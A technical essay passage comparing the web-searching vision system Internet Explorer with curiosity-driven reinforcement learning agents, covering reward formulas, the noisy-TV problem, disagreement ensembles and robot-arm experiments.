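Li and colleagues give one figure for each setting, without error bars, but the test set sizes allow a rough estimate of the sampling error. Pets has 3,663 test images, and at an accuracy near 90% the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the 1.2-point lead over CLIP without class names could be chance. On Birdsnap, with 1,849 test images, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and the 5.7-point lead with class names is probably real. These estimates leave out the variation between runs, which could be considerable because the system picks its queries at random and may take several rounds to find its first picture of a cat. The code is public, but Google's results change, so nobody can repeat a run exactly.

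The system also never searched for anything outside WordNet, apart from class names. This weakens the original argument for using the live web, since a product too new for ImageNet is probably also too new for a fixed list of nouns. Li and colleagues point out that users can add their own terms, and that adding Wikipedia's page titles and common phrases would bring the vocabulary to about 500,000 concepts, but they didn't test either option.

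Li and colleagues also did not test what happens if somebody manipulates the search results. The program trains on every picture it downloads, and no person looks at them first. It ignores captions, so an attacker would gain nothing by mislabelling pictures, but could still publish doctored ones under a common search term. The relevance reward offers little protection, because a doctored photograph of a beagle still resembles a beagle and would probably stay in the collection for later rounds. The researchers also describe no filter for illegal or abusive images, which the program may well encounter when it downloads a million pictures.

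The pictures belong to other people, too. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they downloaded and trained on them under fair use guidelines for research. Fair use is an exception in American copyright law that courts apply case by case, so a company that ran the same program to build a product couldn't assume the same justification would apply.

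## Is Internet Explorer a curious agent?

Li, Brown and colleagues (2022) first presented Internet Explorer under a different name, in a short workshop paper called *Internet Curiosity*. They described it as a "curiosity-driven" vision program that searches the web for training images. In the conference paper a year later, they wrote about relevance instead. By then, Pathak and Efros had published several papers on curious agents. Those papers define curiosity exactly, so readers can check how well the word fits Internet Explorer.

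### A reward for surprise

Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare. An agent rewarded only for finding one object in a large building learns nothing until it finds the object by chance. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) therefore added a reward that the agent calculates itself from the error in its prediction of what it will see next. They compare the agent to a three-year-old who keeps busy on a playground even though college and a job are too far off to motivate her.

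Pathak and colleagues have the agent predict features instead of every pixel, and they train two networks so that the features leave out things like leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that predicted every pixel would stay curious about the leaves forever, because it could never predict where each one would be.

The inverse model receives the features of two successive views, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁), and guesses which action aₜ the agent took between them. A wall that looks closer is a sign that the agent stepped forward, so the features need to include the wall. The leaves give no clue about the action, so the features have no reason to include them. The forward model receives φ(sₜ) and the action, and predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁). The curiosity reward is

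rₜ = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where η sets the size of the reward. As the forward model gets better at predicting a room, the reward for staying there falls and the agent does better by moving on. If the task has a reward of its own, the agent tries to maximise the sum of the two.

Pathak and colleagues tested a curious agent in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, starting about 270 steps away by the shortest route. The same learning algorithm scored 0% without curiosity and 100% with it, while an earlier exploration method called VIME averaged 46.1%. From a room 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of three runs, and the agent without curiosity never did.

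Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It got through just over 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. They suggest it learned this because an agent that dies sees only a small part of the game, which soon becomes predictable. The agent never got past a pit 38% of the way through the level, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

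### Noisy televisions and short memories

The inverse model protects the agent from noise that it can't influence. When Pathak and colleagues filled 40% of the agent's view in VizDoom with white noise, it still scored 100%, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. The protection fails if the agent can cause the noise itself.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues, including Pathak and Efros, showed this with a television in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They put the television in a maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. A new picture on the screen is good evidence of what the agent just did, so the inverse model has a reason to include the picture in the features. But the forward model can never learn which picture comes next, so the agent can keep surprising itself by changing the channel. This is called the "noisy TV"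 problem.

The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training. An agent with no curiosity never found the goal in the same maze, even without a television, so a distracted agent can still be better than one with no curiosity. Burda and colleagues didn't see the problem in any of their video games, but they warn that it can occur even when the environment isn't truly random, because a model that is too weak to learn something will keep predicting it badly.

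Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, proposed a solution. They train five forward models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

rₜ = (1/5) Σ ‖fᵢ(xₜ, aₜ) − f̄(xₜ, aₜ)‖²

Here fᵢ is the prediction of model i and f̄ is the average of all five predictions. In an unexplored room, the models' predictions differ, so the reward is high. In front of the television, all five models gradually learn to predict the average of the possible pictures. That prediction is nearly always wrong, so the 2017 reward would stay high, but the new reward falls towards zero because the five predictions become nearly the same.

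In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the agent always saw another 0 after a 0, and a random digit from 2 to 9 after a 1. The prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s no matter how much the agent had seen, while the disagreement reward dropped to almost nothing for both. In the maze, disagreement did about as well as prediction error when there was no television, and better when there was one.

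Agents can also earn the 2017 reward by returning to places that the forward model still predicts badly. Goli, Kerr and colleagues (2026), in *Remember to be Curious*, trained agents with the 2017 method in realistic 3D scans of buildings. The agents ended up spinning in place or stuck against obstacles. Goli and colleagues explain on their project website that the forward model learns slowly, over many episodes. It may still predict a room badly a minute after the agent has seen it, so the agent can loop back and collect the same reward again.

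They solved this by replacing the forward model with a 3D reconstruction of the scene that takes in each new view immediately, and by giving the agent a memory of its own views. The agent then saw about 75% of the surfaces in unfamiliar buildings within 1,024 steps. When they limited the reconstruction to the last 64 views, the agent stayed close to where it had started.

### The evidence for a link

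The clearest sign that Internet Explorer grew out of this research is in the abstract of the 2022 workshop paper, where Li and colleagues write that the program calculates "an image-level curiosity reward" for each picture and uses text similarity to pass these rewards on to untried queries. But they say the reward is meant to find the images most useful for training, and they don't mention surprise or prediction error. None of the paper's 11 references is about curiosity.

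In the conference paper, Li and colleagues cite other work by Pathak but none of his papers on curiosity. Their rule for drawing queries at random comes from a 1991 paper by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

In the slides for his thesis defence, Brown draws a "Robot Explorer" that acts, observes and receives rewards next to an "Internet Explorer" that does the same with search queries and their results. On another slide, he writes that the model should "focus on knowledge gaps". This is close to the idea behind the 2017 reward, although he lists Internet Explorer's reward as "relevant training data".

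The relevance reward doesn't measure knowledge gaps. A new photograph of a beagle gets a high score on Pets even if the network already represents beagles well. The names and slides are good evidence of how the researchers thought about the project, but we should judge the reward by its formula and the images it selects.

### Surprise and resemblance

The two formulas reward nearly opposite things. The 2017 reward is the distance between what the agent predicted and what it saw, so it is high for unfamiliar views, while the relevance reward is the average similarity between a new picture and known ones, so it is high for familiar pictures. For lists of numbers scaled to length 1, half the squared distance between two lists equals 1 minus their cosine similarity, so distance rises exactly as similarity falls. The comparison is imperfect because the 2017 agent compares a view with its own prediction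 of that view, while Internet Explorer compares a picture with other pictures.

Li and colleagues did test a reward that is closer to surprise. They ran the system on Food101 with class names and three different rewards:

| Reward for a downloaded image | Accuracy on Food101 (%) |
|---|---|
| The network's training loss on the image | 81.2 |
| Similarity to the nearest target image | 83.2 |
| Average similarity to the 15 nearest target images | 84.6 |

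The training loss is high when the network fails to match two altered crops of the same photograph, which makes it a kind of prediction error. Using this loss as a reward favoured noisy pictures unlike anything in the target dataset, because their crops are hard to match. Rewarding similarity to a single target image also went wrong, because Food101 contains a few odd pictures that made black images, text and zebras look relevant.

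A program that rewards itself for high loss and ends up collecting noise behaves much like a curious agent in front of a noisy television. This comparison is an interpretation that Li and colleagues don't make, and it is imperfect. The agent keeps watching the television because nobody could learn to predict the noise, but some of the pictures that the loss favoured may have been learnable and unrelated to food.

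For that reason, the 2019 solution would probably not have been enough. The predictions of its five models would eventually agree on pure noise, but they would differ on accordions, satellite dishes and everything else the models had not yet seen. An agent can use this disagreement to detect whether there is something left to learn, but not whether it is worth learning for a system built for food photographs.

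The result is compatible with Li and colleagues' argument about hard negatives, even though that argument sounds like a case for rewarding high loss. Their argument concerns how much a downloaded picture raises the loss on the target images by being easy to confuse with them, whereas the reward that failed measures the loss on the downloaded picture itself. A photograph of static has a high loss of its own, but it is unlikely to be confused with a plate of spaghetti.

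The test is small, with one dataset and one figure per reward. Food101 has over 25,000 test images, so sampling error is only about 0.2 points, but the variation between runs is unknown. The test may also understate how poorly the loss guides the search. If half the searches used the class names, as they normally do when the system has them, the system would have found plenty of food pictures even with a useless reward. The 81.2% is no higher than what Li and colleagues got from class names and random related concepts, without descriptors.

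### Curiosity with a goal, or targeted search?

There is a reasonable case for calling Internet Explorer curious. Burda and colleagues define an intrinsic reward as one the agent generates itself, and the relevance reward fits that definition, since no person or website supplies it. They also wrote in 2018 that their wider goal was to use many environments without designed rewards to get better at "a task of interest", which fairly describes Internet Explorer if the web takes the place of those environments. On this view, the target dataset directs the agent's curiosity, much as taking up birdwatching makes a person curious about birds.

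Burda and colleagues define curiosity more narrowly, as an intrinsic reward based on prediction error. The main practical difference is that a curious agent's reward for something falls as the agent learns to predict it. This could do harm in the Super Mario experiments. When Pathak and colleagues took an agent trained on the first level and trained it further on the third, it got stuck at a hard spot, its reward faded as what it saw became predictable, and it played worse than before. Internet Explorer's reward doesn't fall with familiarity, so the thousandth picture of a beagle can score as high as the first. Returning to the same places was a failure for the agents that Goli and colleagues studied, but Internet Explorer is designed to return to the concepts that score highest.

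The uncertainty bonus that Internet Explorer uses to rank untried concepts is the part of the system that most resembles curiosity. The system adds this bonus to predicted relevance, much as the 2017 agent adds a curiosity reward to its task reward. The bonus is especially close to the 2019 agent's disagreement measure. Each agent can calculate its measure before it acts, and both measures shrink as the agents gather evidence. However, the 2019 agent is uncertain about what it will see, while Internet Explorer is uncertain only about how relevant the results will be.

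This bonus applies only in the first ten rounds, and Li and colleagues report no run without it, so nobody knows how much it contributes. Internet Explorer is therefore best described as a targeted search with an exploration bonus. Its task is a version of the bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of many slot machines while paying for every try. A curious agent in a maze faces a harder problem because it may have to cross several familiar rooms without reward to reach a new one, whereas Internet Explorer can reach any concept in its vocabulary with a single search.

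A more curious version could reward pictures that are relevant and that the network can still learn from, so the score for beagles would fall once the network had learned them well. In his thesis, Brown lists better measures of an image's usefulness among the next steps, but he doesn't propose this one.

### Robots that choose their own data

Choosing data well matters even more for a robot, which has to move to produce each training example. The 2019 paper on disagreement includes a test on a real robot arm. Pathak ran that study with Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta of Carnegie Mellon. He and Gupta later founded the robotics company Skild AI.

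The robot arm stood at a table with three objects on it. For each action, it chose a point on the table, an angle, and whether to push or grasp. Its only reward was the disagreement among its five forward models' predictions of the next camera image. In this sense, the robot chose its own training data, although people had to put the objects back when none were left in front of it.

After 700 interactions, Pathak and colleagues tested the arm on objects it had never handled. About 67% of its actions touched an object, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm trained on prediction error. The last comparison isn't entirely fair to prediction error, the older reward, because some of the gap must come from how the two arms were trained. Disagreement doesn't depend on what happens after an action, so the researchers could calculate directly how to change the arm's behaviour to increase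 it. The other arm had to learn by trial and error, which takes far more examples.

The arm had no target dataset and didn't need one, because the objects on its almost empty table were about the only thing that made the outcome of an action hard to predict. An agent looking for uncertainty would soon find them. But uncertainty is everywhere on the web, so a program looking for it there would have little reason to end up with pictures of cats and dogs.

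Brown also names robotics and video as areas where Internet Explorer could be useful. For example, a robot's camera images could serve as the target dataset, and the system could search the web for similar scenes. The robot would then learn to see from pictures the system picked, but it would still have to push things itself to learn what happens when it does.
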